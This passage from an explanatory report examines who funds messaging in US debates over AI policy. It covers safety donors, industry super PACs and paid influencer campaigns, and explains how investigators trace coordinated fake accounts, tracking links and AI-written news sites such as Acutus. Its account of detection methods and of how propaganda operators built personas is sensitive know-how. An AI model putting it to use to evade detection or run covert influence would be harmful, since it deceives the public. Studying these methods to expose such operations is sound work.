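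Some of this research is public, including *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people. It argues that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see themselves in the story. In its summary, the Centre for Future Generations, which took part in the study, singles out risks to jobs and children. Weiss-Blatt, in a post excerpted in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, treats the research as a sign that "doomers" are changing their message because the old one didn't work.

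Testing messages is routine in politics and advertising, and it doesn't make a message false. But it favors the messages that persuade people, which may not be about what most worries the sponsor. If a group mainly fears extinction but advertises about children because that message tested better, viewers may misunderstand what the group wants. Think Big's advertisements, which praised candidates for their stance on MAGA and left out AI, have the same problem.

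How much this matters depends on the policy. Rules for chatbots used by minors would address the harm described in an advertisement about children. Limits on training the next frontier model might do very little for a teenager attached to an existing chatbot.

In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune). Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's research, which traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, Sam Bankman-Fried. He cited polling as evidence that "propaganda money" had worked, because 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United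 States.

The $1 billion is Weiss-Blatt's estimate of spending to study or reduce existential risk, and some of it pays for technical research rather than publicity. The polling doesn't isolate the donors' influence, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides their exposure to effective altruists.

The public's fears are also evidence against Sacks's theory, because if the donors had manufactured public opinion, people should worry most about what the donors worry about. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. The Seismic Foundation's finding that extinction came last supports him. This argument will weaken as safety groups spend more on messages about jobs and children, because the public's fears will then match the sponsored messages regardless of which came first.

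Weiss-Blatt has a better argument when she calls the movement "a top down one". Her map lists hundreds of organisations, many with the same few donors. Adelstein answers that the groups share language but don't necessarily coordinate, and calls the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". Both descriptions could be accurate. Sharing a donor doesn't prove that groups coordinate their messaging, but if the donor chose a hundred groups because they already agreed, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent verdicts.

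Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits. Sacks also has a stake in the dispute. He came to the White House from venture capital and has since launched his own AI super PAC.

### Humans First

Humans First presents itself as a nonpartisan movement that gives ordinary people control over the direction of AI. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls it a fake grassroots movement built to persuade conservatives to support AI regulation. According to the article, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated the group in California while working at the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The group's website doesn't mention them. The article also says the group's early Instagram account consisted almost entirely of staff from organisations aligned with effective altruism.

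If that is right, Humans First left out something its audience would want to know, much as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition did in its emails. But The Dossier traces the money to the founders' employer, not to Humans First. Employees can start a group in their own time, and OpenAI says much the same about Brockman's donations. The founders' jobs are no better proof that Coefficient Giving funds Humans First than Brockman's gifts are that OpenAI funds a super PAC.

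The public face of Humans First was Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's show *War Room*. The group introduced him as a co-founder and now calls him a senior fellow. Max Tegmark, a prominent figure in effective altruism, had invited Allen to a meeting in Manhattan and then to a conference in New Orleans in January 2026, where about 90 political and civic leaders produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the AFL-CIO union federation signed it. The Dossier grants that Bannon's and Beck's scepticism may be genuine but says the organisers "harvested" it.

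Openly coordinating people who hold real opinions isn't astroturfing. The Dossier's strongest complaint is about the founders missing from the Humans First website. It also claims that the group is really a "censorship vehicle", but offers no internal documents to show that motive. The article is openly partisan and includes no reply from the group.

### Sabine Hossenfelder's offer

On 5 September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about an offer to tell her viewers that AI would kill them. According to Huxiu, a lobbying firm that wouldn't name its client offered her a high fee. The firm had written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and specified how frightened she should look, and it left little room for changes. She turned the offer down.

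This would be worse than a sponsor's credit that viewers overlook. Hossenfelder's audience comes for her own judgement, including her ratings of how much nonsense an idea contains. If the account is accurate, the firm wanted to supply that judgement for a client it wouldn't identify even to her.

Nobody has publicly identified the client. Safety donors seem the most likely because few others would pay for a video about extinction, but that is an inference. Huxiu's essay moves straight from Hossenfelder's story to FLI's recruitment page, which could leave readers thinking that FLI made the offer, but the essay presents no evidence of that. Hossenfelder also said that people pay creators to promote technological optimism and that most such deals stay undisclosed. One rejected offer can't show how common either kind of deal is.

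4 gravitons' *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026), a physicist's blog post, attributes the approach to effective altruists and presents it as less sinister. US public television has long accepted grants from government departments, foundations and companies for programmes on subjects they want children to learn about. The post argues that a science educator can accept such a grant, but someone who sells independent judgement, as Hossenfelder does, cannot. It argues that journalists can similarly take money for travel or for learning about a subject, but not for a conclusion chosen in advance.

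The comparison with children's television works best when the facts are settled, as with the alphabet. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so a grant to "educate" people about it may favour one side of the argument. The blog post also doesn't address the script or the unnamed client, which are the most serious parts of Hossenfelder's account and terms that an educator shouldn't accept either.

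### Can donors buy a sincere opinion?

Defenders of the funding reply that open sponsorship isn't the same as a false identity, and that donors mostly support people who already hold the view. The first argument fits SciShow well, because viewers knew who Green was and could learn who paid, but it doesn't cover Hossenfelder's unnamed client.

Some evidence supports the second reply. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Digital Media Accelerator*, a listing for FLI's programme, calls for creators who already have a following and are interested in raising awareness of AI risk. The Frame Fellowship is a weaker example, because most of its fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. They may have come to believe what they posted, but the programme helped create their interest as well as funding it.

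A donor's money can change what the public hears without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten creators are worried about AI and ten aren't, and each makes one video a month. If a donor pays the worried creators to make four each, viewers will see four alarming videos for every reassuring one, even though all the creators are sincere. This is industrial selection with a philanthropist in place of a company. Viewers who know about the grants can allow for the imbalance. Still, Adelstein is right that a rich person's belief in a risk is not an argument against it.

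### Anthropic's $40 million

Safety philanthropy is hardest to distinguish from company lobbying in the case of Public First Action, the nonprofit that wants binding rules for frontier companies. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to the group. In July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and specified that neither donation could "be used to influence the election of any candidate". Bloomberg Government had described the first donation as money for candidates in its headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

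The restriction can have little effect even if Anthropic's wording is accurate. For example, a nonprofit might have $20 million from other donors and plan to split it evenly between education and elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, the nonprofit can spend the company's money on education and all of the other donors' money on elections, doubling its election budget.

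Public First Action does put money into elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in a single reporting period. That doesn't show that Anthropic's restriction was broken, since the group has other donors. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's first gift was at most a quarter of the total.

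Public First Action doesn't have to name those other donors. Anthropic chose to announce its gifts, which is to its credit, but Public First Action has the same legal form as Build American AI and can also hide where its money comes from. The super PACs on both sides also tend to avoid their main subject. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* points out that most of their advertising is about issues such as healthcare, the cost of living and corruption.

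### Comparing the two sides

According to Gage, pro-industry super PACs had spent $27.9 million on the midterms by 6 November 2026, while safety and populist super PACs had spent $44.4 million. The $44.4 million combines the safety and populist factions, which Gage wants kept apart.

These figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI politics. One of its writers, Shakeel Hashim, is plainly unsympathetic to the industry's network. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), he quotes his own earlier description of its aim, to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians". But according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the data come from federal filings, which anyone can check. The totals still depend on definitions. Hashim and Irwin put the spending of Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million in mid-October,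 slightly more than Gage's later total for the whole pro-industry side.

The fundraising balance also changed quickly. In July, Axios still described safety groups as far behind. Leading the Future then reported no new donations for the third quarter, and Brockman cancelled a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected.

The midterm figures cover only super PAC spending. They leave out FLI's $8 million campaign and whatever Build American AI has spent on policy advertisements and creators, so they can't show which side spends more on messages about AI overall.

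| | Pro-industry groups | Safety and populist groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midterm spending | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Other known money | Build American AI says it has $50 million in cash | FLI budgeted up to $8 million for advertisements and $100,000 a month for creators |
| Disclosure | Some creators' posts say "ad" without naming the sponsor; many others probably have no label | SciShow named ControlAI; Humans First's website omits its founders |
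| Hidden donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Editorial control | SM4 supplied a sample script | Frame set a quota for the subject; Hossenfelder's unidentified client wanted a full script |
| False personas | An investigation linked two anonymous accounts to Build American AI | No comparable case in the critics' accounts described here |

The industry's side has the worse documented record on disclosure. Model Republic estimates that more than 80 influencers on X have probably taken money to promote a series of largely pro-industry articles, mostly without saying so. The safety side has lapses too. *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026) links a public relations firm to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. But nobody has documented undisclosed safety payments to creators on the scale Model Republic describes.

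Some of this difference could come from where investigators looked. Model Republic concentrates on AI companies, so it is more likely to find misconduct by industry groups. But motivated investigators, including Weiss-Blatt and The Dossier, also scrutinise the safety movement, and they have accused it of hiding founders, sharing donors and testing messages. They would have had strong reason to publicise a fake account like "John Doomer" if they had traced one to a safety group.

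## How fake accounts and paid posts are traced

Investigators seldom see a payment. They usually look for behaviour that people acting independently would rarely have in common, measure it, and ask how often it would occur by chance. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) described a general version of this method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* and tried it on five collections of posts from Twitter (now X).

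The investigator first guesses what the accounts might have in common, such as the links, pictures or hashtags they post, when they post, or details of their profiles. The investigator then records which accounts show each trait, scores pairs of accounts for similarity, discards the weak scores and looks for clusters among the remaining accounts.

Some behaviour is so unusual that investigators hardly need a score to flag it. Pacheco and colleagues found 23 accounts that had used the same Twitter handle within five days. Another six accounts swapped seven handles among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect donations from both sides. Creation dates can also reveal a network. In 2024 CyberScoop reported on a network that spread false claims about Muslims in Canada, and many of its accounts, pages and websites had been created around February of the same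 year.

Timing is harder to judge because people often share the same link, so one match means little. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) explains that such sharing becomes suspicious when the same accounts do it repeatedly within a short time. It describes one study that drew a connection between accounts if they had retweeted the same message within ten seconds of its appearance.

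The choice of time window is a compromise. Pacheco and colleagues looked for groups that promoted obscure cryptocurrencies so they could sell them at a higher price, and counted two posts as a match if they fell in the same half-hour. A shorter window would have found far fewer matches, and a day-long window would have produced many false ones. They also ignored accounts with fewer than eight posts, since any two people might post at the same time once or twice by chance.

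### Scoring two accounts

One common measure is called cosine similarity. For accounts that have each shared a set of links, it is:

similarity = links in common ÷ √(links shared by A × links shared by B)

If two accounts have each shared five links, and four of those links are the same, the score is 4 ÷ √(5 × 5), or 0.8. Accounts with identical sets of links score 1, and accounts with no links in common score 0. Another measure, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of links in common by the number of different links that either account shared. Here that is 4 ÷ 6, so the same two accounts score only 0.67. A claim that two accounts are "80% similar" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure the investigator used.

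The simple formula also treats every link alike, although two accounts both sharing the day's biggest news story is almost no evidence of coordination. Pacheco and colleagues therefore gave popular items less weight. In the usual version, a link's weight is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. The score is the sum of the squared weights of the common links, divided by √(the same sum for all of A's links × the same sum for all of B's).

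If 500 of 1,000 accounts posted each of the four links that a pair has in common, and only 10 posted each link that just one of the pair posted, the weights are 0.69 for the links in common and 4.61 for the others. Weighting then lowers the pair's score from 0.8 to 0.08. If the counts are reversed, so that the links in common are the rare ones, the score rises to 0.99.

### Fans and activists

A high score is evidence of coordination only if it would be unusual among people who weren't coordinating. If two people each pick five articles at random from the same 1,000, the chance that they have at least four in common is about 1 in 1.7 billion. Even 10,000 people picking this way, who form about 50 million pairs, would probably not produce such a match.

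But people don't pick articles at random. If those 10,000 people are all fans of a small website with only 20 articles, each pair has about a 1 in 200 chance of scoring 0.8 or more, and we should expect roughly 245,000 such pairs without any coordination. Giving popular links less weight won't solve this, because links to a small website look rare in a large collection of posts.

Activists can look even more suspicious. Pacheco and colleagues searched posts from around the 2018 US midterms for accounts that had used identical sequences of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest group they found on one day had 404 accounts, whose owners had used an app called Backfire Trump to tweet at the president about gun deaths on their behalf. The accounts were coordinated, but the app's name and purpose were public. One of the smallest groups was a pair of accounts promoting candidates endorsed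 by an animal-welfare organization. Share buttons on news sites can also lead strangers to post the same words.

Pacheco and colleagues say their method doesn't identify intent or distinguish authentic accounts from fake ones. It also doesn't distinguish people from software. In two of the three cases where they could check, most of the coordinated accounts scored low on a test for bots.

They also didn't formally compare their results with chance. In three of the five cases they kept only the most similar 0.5% or 1% of pairs, a rule that will always produce some suspects, even if nobody is coordinating. They then inspected the clusters by hand. For future work they suggested shuffling the data many times to see how often a score as high as the real one appears. This would be better, but it would rule out only luck. Fans of the small website would still score far higher than the shuffled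 data, because they have a reason to share the same links.

Investigators can avoid much of this trouble by looking for something that a fan would be unlikely to have.

### Urban Legend's tracking links

Model Republic found such a trait in November 2026 when it investigated Urban Legend, an influencer marketing agency with many right-wing creators. Urban Legend pays creators for results, such as clicks, sign-ups or donations, so it has to know which creator sent each visitor. The tracking usually works like this:

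1. The influencer posts a shortened bit.ly link to an article.
2. The link forwards the reader to an address at mycreator.studio, which contains a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. That address forwards the reader to the article, often adding a tag that gives "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

This happens almost instantly, so a reader would normally notice only the article. Click tracking is routine online, but it is less usual for an intermediary, rather than the destination site, to do the tracking.

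Philip Dowdell, who carried out the investigation, found over 8,000 posts whose links passed through mycreator.studio. Most were unrelated to AI, but he identified at least two dozen AI-related campaigns, each built around a different article, and more than 80 influencers on X who had taken part in them.

Several pieces of evidence indicate that mycreator.studio belongs to Urban Legend's operation. In 2022 WIRED identified exc.to as another address the agency used in its campaigns. A creator who told WIRED they had contracted with Urban Legend had used exc.to links, and in 2021 those links were already passing through mycreator.studio. The tags also point to Urban Legend, and Dowdell found none that named another source without also naming the agency. The influencer Kaya Jones, who had shared more than a hundred of the tracked links, also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer",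 with a referral link to the agency's website.

An influencer's tracked link is much better evidence of payment than the similar wording in January's posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which unpaid allies could have copied from each other. Anyone who copied the link would also copy its code, so the original influencer would get the credit for any clicks, and an investigator would notice two accounts posting the same code.

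Even so, the links don't prove that every influencer earned money from every post. Under Urban Legend's terms, as archived in December 2023, creators were to be paid fees for "Conversions", so a post that nobody clicked may have earned nothing. Model Republic wrote that the influencers had "likely been paid", which seems right. Five days later, the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, left out "likely". According to a summary of the article, more than 80 influencers promoted Nvidia's chip exports, but Model Republic's figure covers all the AI campaigns, including articles about "woke" AI.

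Urban Legend declined to comment.

### Why the clients are harder to identify

The tracking code identifies the influencer and the campaign, but an outsider can't tell from it who hired the agency. To work that out, Model Republic relied mostly on what the articles argued and who had written them.

Several campaigns suited Nvidia by promoting its letter on open-weights AI (models that anyone can download and run), an interview with Jensen Huang (who has since resigned as its chief executive), and the sale of its H200 chips to China. But the chip sales were also Trump administration policy, and plenty of people had political reasons to praise them. If five organisations would benefit equally from an article and were equally likely to pay to promote it, the benefit alone would give each a 20% chance of being the client.

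Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to David Sacks. Schachtel's job makes it more likely that the group was involved. But a donor who liked his articles or the websites that published them could also have paid for the promotion.

Someone appears to have paid for some of the articles as well as the posts. Trending Politics, a conservative site, had filed four of its five promoted articles under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells "native editorial advertisements", published an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend's first link to it appeared within two and a half hours. The timing suggests that the agency knew the article was coming, though an efficient agency might also pick up a new article that quickly. The sites didn't respond to requests for comment.

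The campaigns probably had more than one client. One post named Build American AI, part of the political network that OpenAI's president helps to fund, but one of the most common themes was that OpenAI and Anthropic are "woke" and not sufficiently aligned with the Trump administration. A single client would be unlikely to pay for both. Three of the promoted articles also took a cautious view of AI. Urban Legend takes on clients with conflicting aims, so knowing who paid for one campaign is little help in working out who paid for another.

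### The pro-Nvidia accounts

Six days before its Urban Legend article, Model Republic published *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, which describes a different kind of operation. More than 400 apparent sockpuppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit had posted thousands of times about AI chips since November 2025, usually taking Nvidia's side. They opposed limits on exports to China, played down chip smuggling and attacked Anthropic over its views on safety.

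The influencers in the Urban Legend campaigns are mostly real people with followings. These accounts claimed to belong to ordinary people, including day traders, a nurse's aide, a data scientist and a pencil sketch artist.

The investigation began with similar replies to a Financial Times report about Huang in early November. Dozens of accounts defended him, and six of them replied in nearly the same words that he had already said in May that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips weren't going to China.

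Six similar replies would be weak evidence on their own, because Huang's statement was public and admirers of Nvidia could have repeated it from a news story or from each other. The accounts' other behaviour is harder to explain that way. Dozens of them had replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who advocates export controls. One account sent Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove the same insult three times in eight minutes. The network also supports the Rapid Support Forces, a militia in Sudan's civil war that the United States has accused of genocide. Admirers of Nvidia don't usually take an interest in that militia, but a company that posts for several clients might well promote both.

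The locations are suspicious too. X lists about 320 of the 400 accounts (80%) as being in the United States, but warns that the location "may not be accurate" for nearly all of those 320. The warning suggests that the user connects through a VPN or proxy, which hides the user's location. Many people use a VPN for privacy, so a single warning proves nothing, but if 5% of ordinary American accounts carried it (an invented figure), we would expect to see it on only about 16 of the 320. This comparison is fair only if the investigators didn't use the warning to choose the accounts, because then nearly all of them would have it whether or not they were fake.

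Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. Even if that is right, someone else could have hired the operation. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company had recently learned of the accounts and was trying to identify their source, so far without success.

Nvidia would presumably give this answer if it had nothing to do with the accounts, but it might also give it if a subcontractor had hired the network. A supporter, an investor or another company with an interest in exports could also have paid for it. An opponent could conceivably have done so to embarrass Nvidia, but posting obscure replies for a year would be a slow way to do that.

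### OpenAI's report on accounts in China

When someone uses ChatGPT to write propaganda, OpenAI can see what they asked for, which no outside investigator can. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and thinks probably originated in China.

OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in English and Chinese, posing as Americans from various backgrounds. They connected through VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. They also asked for comic strips that blamed demand from data centres and AI for rising prices at a power-grid operator's auctions and said ordinary households would pay. Accounts on X then posted the results with links to genuine news stories.

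The operators also used ChatGPT to edit their work reports, some of which explained how to build believable personas and keep Facebook from detecting coordinated accounts. From this and other evidence, OpenAI concluded that the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial-level government clients.

Prompts are stronger evidence of coordination than similar posts. Two similar comments might mean only that one person copied another, but OpenAI could match the comments on X to the requests that produced them. Language and VPN use are weaker evidence of who the operators were, because people write Simplified Chinese in many countries and a VPN hides the user's location. The work reports are more informative, although an employee might exaggerate to the boss.

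The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American tariffs and technological dominance. Its operators asked for cartoons of President Trump and specified that they shouldn't show China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI thought the group probably served the interests of the Chinese Communist Party but couldn't establish which institution the operators worked for.

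OpenAI also connected this group to accounts on X that falsely claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from its models, so OpenAI had no prompts to examine and relied on the kind of evidence outsiders use. Accounts from both groups had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours, and one group had reposted the other's material. The accounts that quoted the post were new in late 2025 and had few or no followers. The connection is plausible but less certain than the report's findings from prompts.

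OpenAI rated the Tech and Tariffs campaign Category One on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation has spread. Category One means that the activity stayed on one platform and there is no evidence that it reached people beyond the community where it began. Category Six is for operations that provoke a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence. Most of the campaign's posts received little or no visible engagement.

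The report doesn't rate the data-centre campaign separately. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity, but says the operators' material appeared on several platforms, which would normally mean Category Two even if hardly anyone saw it. In either category, the campaign is a poor explanation for American opposition to data centres. The accounts also linked to genuine reporting on electricity prices, which readers can judge without settling who was behind the accounts.

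### The investigators' interests

The Midas Project, the watchdog that publishes Model Republic, campaigns on AI companies and lists countering "corporate propaganda" among its activities. Exposing covert pro-industry messaging helps its cause and probably its fundraising. The group is also in a dispute with OpenAI, which subpoenaed it after it published the OpenAI Files, an investigation of the company. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project and wrote the article on the pro-Nvidia accounts, has discussed the subpoena on a Future of Life Institute podcast.

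The Midas Project says it takes no direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or from their leaders. It asks the public for donations. Early in the group's history, Johnston wrote on the fundraising site Manifund that it had about $50,000 in the bank, and he was seeking grants. None of this identifies a major donor, and American charities generally don't have to name their donors publicly.

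The group's policy wouldn't necessarily exclude a grant from a donor with a stake in AI, such as Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who doesn't help to run the company. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which lists grants recommended for Tallinn's money, doesn't include the Midas Project. But the list covers only one year and may be incomplete. The group, which investigates hidden funders, could remove the doubt by publishing a full list of its own donors.

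Model Republic's earlier work gives some idea of how far to trust its attributions. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* covered its investigation of Acutus, the news site with AI "journalists", and described the links to OpenAI as circumstantial. Leading the Future's later statement about its vendor supported a connection between the site and the industry's political network, but not between the site and OpenAI itself.

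OpenAI's stake is larger. It needs data centres, and describes them in its report as "a foundation of US technological leadership". OpenAI benefits if politicians come to associate objections to data centres with Chinese propaganda. Some of the report's language is also political. OpenAI promises to resist "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", which has little to do with identifying who posted a comic strip about electricity prices.

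Two things count in OpenAI's favour. It reported that the campaigns had failed, when a company trying to discredit its opponents would have been tempted to make the campaigns sound influential. It also acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had. Model Republic similarly included the three cautious articles in its account of Urban Legend, though they complicated the story.

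Readers don't have to rely on either investigator's good character where they can check the evidence:

| Investigation | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urban Legend | A public collection of the campaign data, live links and their redirects, the archived terms | Who hired the agency, and who earned what |
| Pro-Nvidia accounts | Archived copies of many posts, X's location warnings | Whether the investigators grouped all 400 accounts correctly |
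| Accounts in China | Screenshots of posts, and any posts that survive | The prompts, connection records and work reports |

The Midas Project's bias is therefore less of a problem for the Urban Legend findings than OpenAI's bias is for its own. A sceptic can follow a tracked link and see whether it passes through mycreator.studio. Nobody outside OpenAI can search its records for any prompts it misread, or for any covert pro-data-centre campaigns it chose not to write about. OpenAI may have good privacy reasons for withholding the prompts, but readers should still be less confident in its findings than if another investigator had seen them.

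### From coordination to a client

People who allege covert influence may claim that the accounts are coordinated, that a particular vendor runs or recruits them, and that a particular client paid. Each claim is harder to prove than the one before it and needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Good evidence | How far the cases get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The accounts are coordinated | Rare shared behaviour that fandom or copying can't easily explain | Strong for Urban Legend, the pro-Nvidia network and OpenAI's two groups; probable for some of the accounts that attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act |
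| A known vendor is behind them | Tracking systems, shared infrastructure, internal records, former workers | Strong for Urban Legend; Model Republic names an operator for the pro-Nvidia network; OpenAI describes a type of company without naming one |
| A known client paid | Contracts, invoices, an admission, a label that names the sponsor | Documented for SM4's work for Build American AI; one Urban Legend post names the same group; unknown for the pro-Nvidia network |

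A reader's confidence can only fall as the claims get more specific. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that some accounts are coordinated, 90% sure that a certain agency ran them if so, and 60% sure that a certain company paid if both are true. The reader should be only 51% sure of the whole story, since 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 is about 0.51. A headline that names the company states the least certain part of the story. The headline blaming Leading the Future for the "John Doomer" account did this.

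Platforms are often in a good position to identify the vendor. In the 2024 case, CyberScoop reports, Meta and OpenAI traced much of the activity to a company called STOIC. Identifying the client generally takes insiders or internal documents. The New York Times' *Israel Secretly Targets U.S. Lawmakers With Influence Campaign on Gaza War* identified Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs as the client behind a network of fake accounts, citing four Israeli officials and documents about the operation.

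## Machine-written commentary and the limits of detection

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from Michael Chen, who said he was a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen wanted comment for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. He gave the full headline of a story he supposedly hadn't written yet, framed it in loaded terms, and offered only a written interview. He wrote from a generic address instead of one in his own name. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who found no trace online of a Michael Chen at Acutus.

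None of these clues means much alone, because real reporters ask loaded questions and small outlets share inboxes. But in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reports that Pangram, a commercial AI detector, classified the email as fully AI-generated. He then tested all 94 articles that Acutus had published since its launch in December 2025. Pangram classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three articles as human-written.

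The best evidence came from the site's code, which anyone could inspect in a browser. The code included a form with a field for "AI Background Context", a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and settings for an "AI interviewer". Chen was therefore probably software. A public database also recorded how an automated reviewer had checked each article. Someone typically resolved all the reviewer's objections within 44 seconds and published the article 10 seconds later. For 42 of the 94 articles, the reviewer's overall verdict was still "needs_revision".

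A human newsroom would not need a button that generates the story. People were still involved, since the form asked them for topics and background. Some articles quoted unnamed Republican operatives whose remarks neatly suited the argument, and Johnston suspects that someone fed these quotes to the software.

The software fooled at least one expert. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of independent journalists. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, reports in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that Chen contacted it in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Another Acutus article attacked John Sherman, a safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if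 they understood the risks of AI. Acutus named the clients of his unrelated video business and wrote that it had asked them whether they would keep working with him.

### The trail to Targeted Victory

Acutus doesn't name an owner. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it. Patrick Hynes, who runs the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus had also quoted Hynes praising the New Hampshire governor's housing policy. Several Acutus articles suited the interests of organisations on Novus's public client list, including the drug industry's trade group, PhRMA. One article attacked the middlemen who manage drug benefits. Its internal source log listed "PhRMA statements", although the article quoted nobody from PhRMA.

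The client list also included Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future.

The evidence that Novus was involved is fairly good, because the site covered pharmaceuticals, New Hampshire housing and Senate races, which have little in common except Novus's business. The evidence connecting the site to Targeted Victory and the super PAC is weaker, because Novus could have run the site for other clients, and Targeted Victory works for others besides the super PAC. Only about 15% of the articles, or roughly 14, were about AI.

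Leading the Future blamed a vendor in its statement, but didn't name the vendor or explain what it had used Acutus for. If the vendor was Targeted Victory, Leading the Future's denial would be hard to believe, because Moffatt helps to run both organizations. The denial would be much more plausible if the vendor was a subcontractor.

The claim became firmer as others repeated it. Johnston's headline said that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* said only that the two were "linked". In a press release, Tech Oversight (2026) stated as fact that Leading the Future "was behind a fake news site". Obsolete wrote that Johnston had caught Build American AI paying the contractor. Johnston's article doesn't establish either of these last two claims.

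Acutus failed as propaganda. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that hardly anyone visited the site and that it had published nothing new since the exposure. The article also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which counted more than 3,700 AI spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023. That figure doesn't show how many of them promote a client's politics.

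### Experts and reporters nobody can find

Inventing a person is more useful if an established outlet quotes or publishes them. *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026), an article in the trade publication Press Gazette, describes three widely quoted experts who appear not to exist. One of them, James Allen of a finance site called Billpin, had appeared dozens of times in outlets such as CBS News and the New York Post. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, banned him after he repeatedly submitted AI-generated text and failed its identity checks. His LinkedIn profile has since disappeared, and he hasn't answered Press Gazette's requests to verify that he exists.

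Qwoted has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts. Some appeared not to exist, some used AI to write, and others commented on subjects outside their expertise. The usual motive is search rankings, since a quoted expert earns a link from a respected news site.

In September, *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) raised questions about four writers with bylines in outlets such as Forbes and Entrepreneur. None of the publications Waugh asked could verify the writers' identities, and Hacker Noon and Information Age removed their articles. A blockchain public relations agency had featured two of the four in case studies on its website. Several of the writers had promoted coins linked to the agency, including Gladius, which collapsed. Gladius raised its money in 2017, years before ChatGPT was released, so whoever praised it then probably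 didn't need AI.

Machine-written articles can also carry a real reporter's name. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, reports that an AI-generated "ghost" took over a fired journalist's byline.

Most of these cases come from finance and cryptocurrency. They show that invented people can get past editors, not that anyone has used them widely in the debate over AI risk.

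### How text detectors work

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is, then choosing among the likelier ones. Early detectors looked for the result of that process. They ran a text through a language model and measured its perplexity, which is roughly how surprising the model found the words:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If p is 0.25 for every word, the perplexity is 4, and if p is 0.05, it is 20. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text, but people who write plainly or in a second language also tend to choose predictable words.

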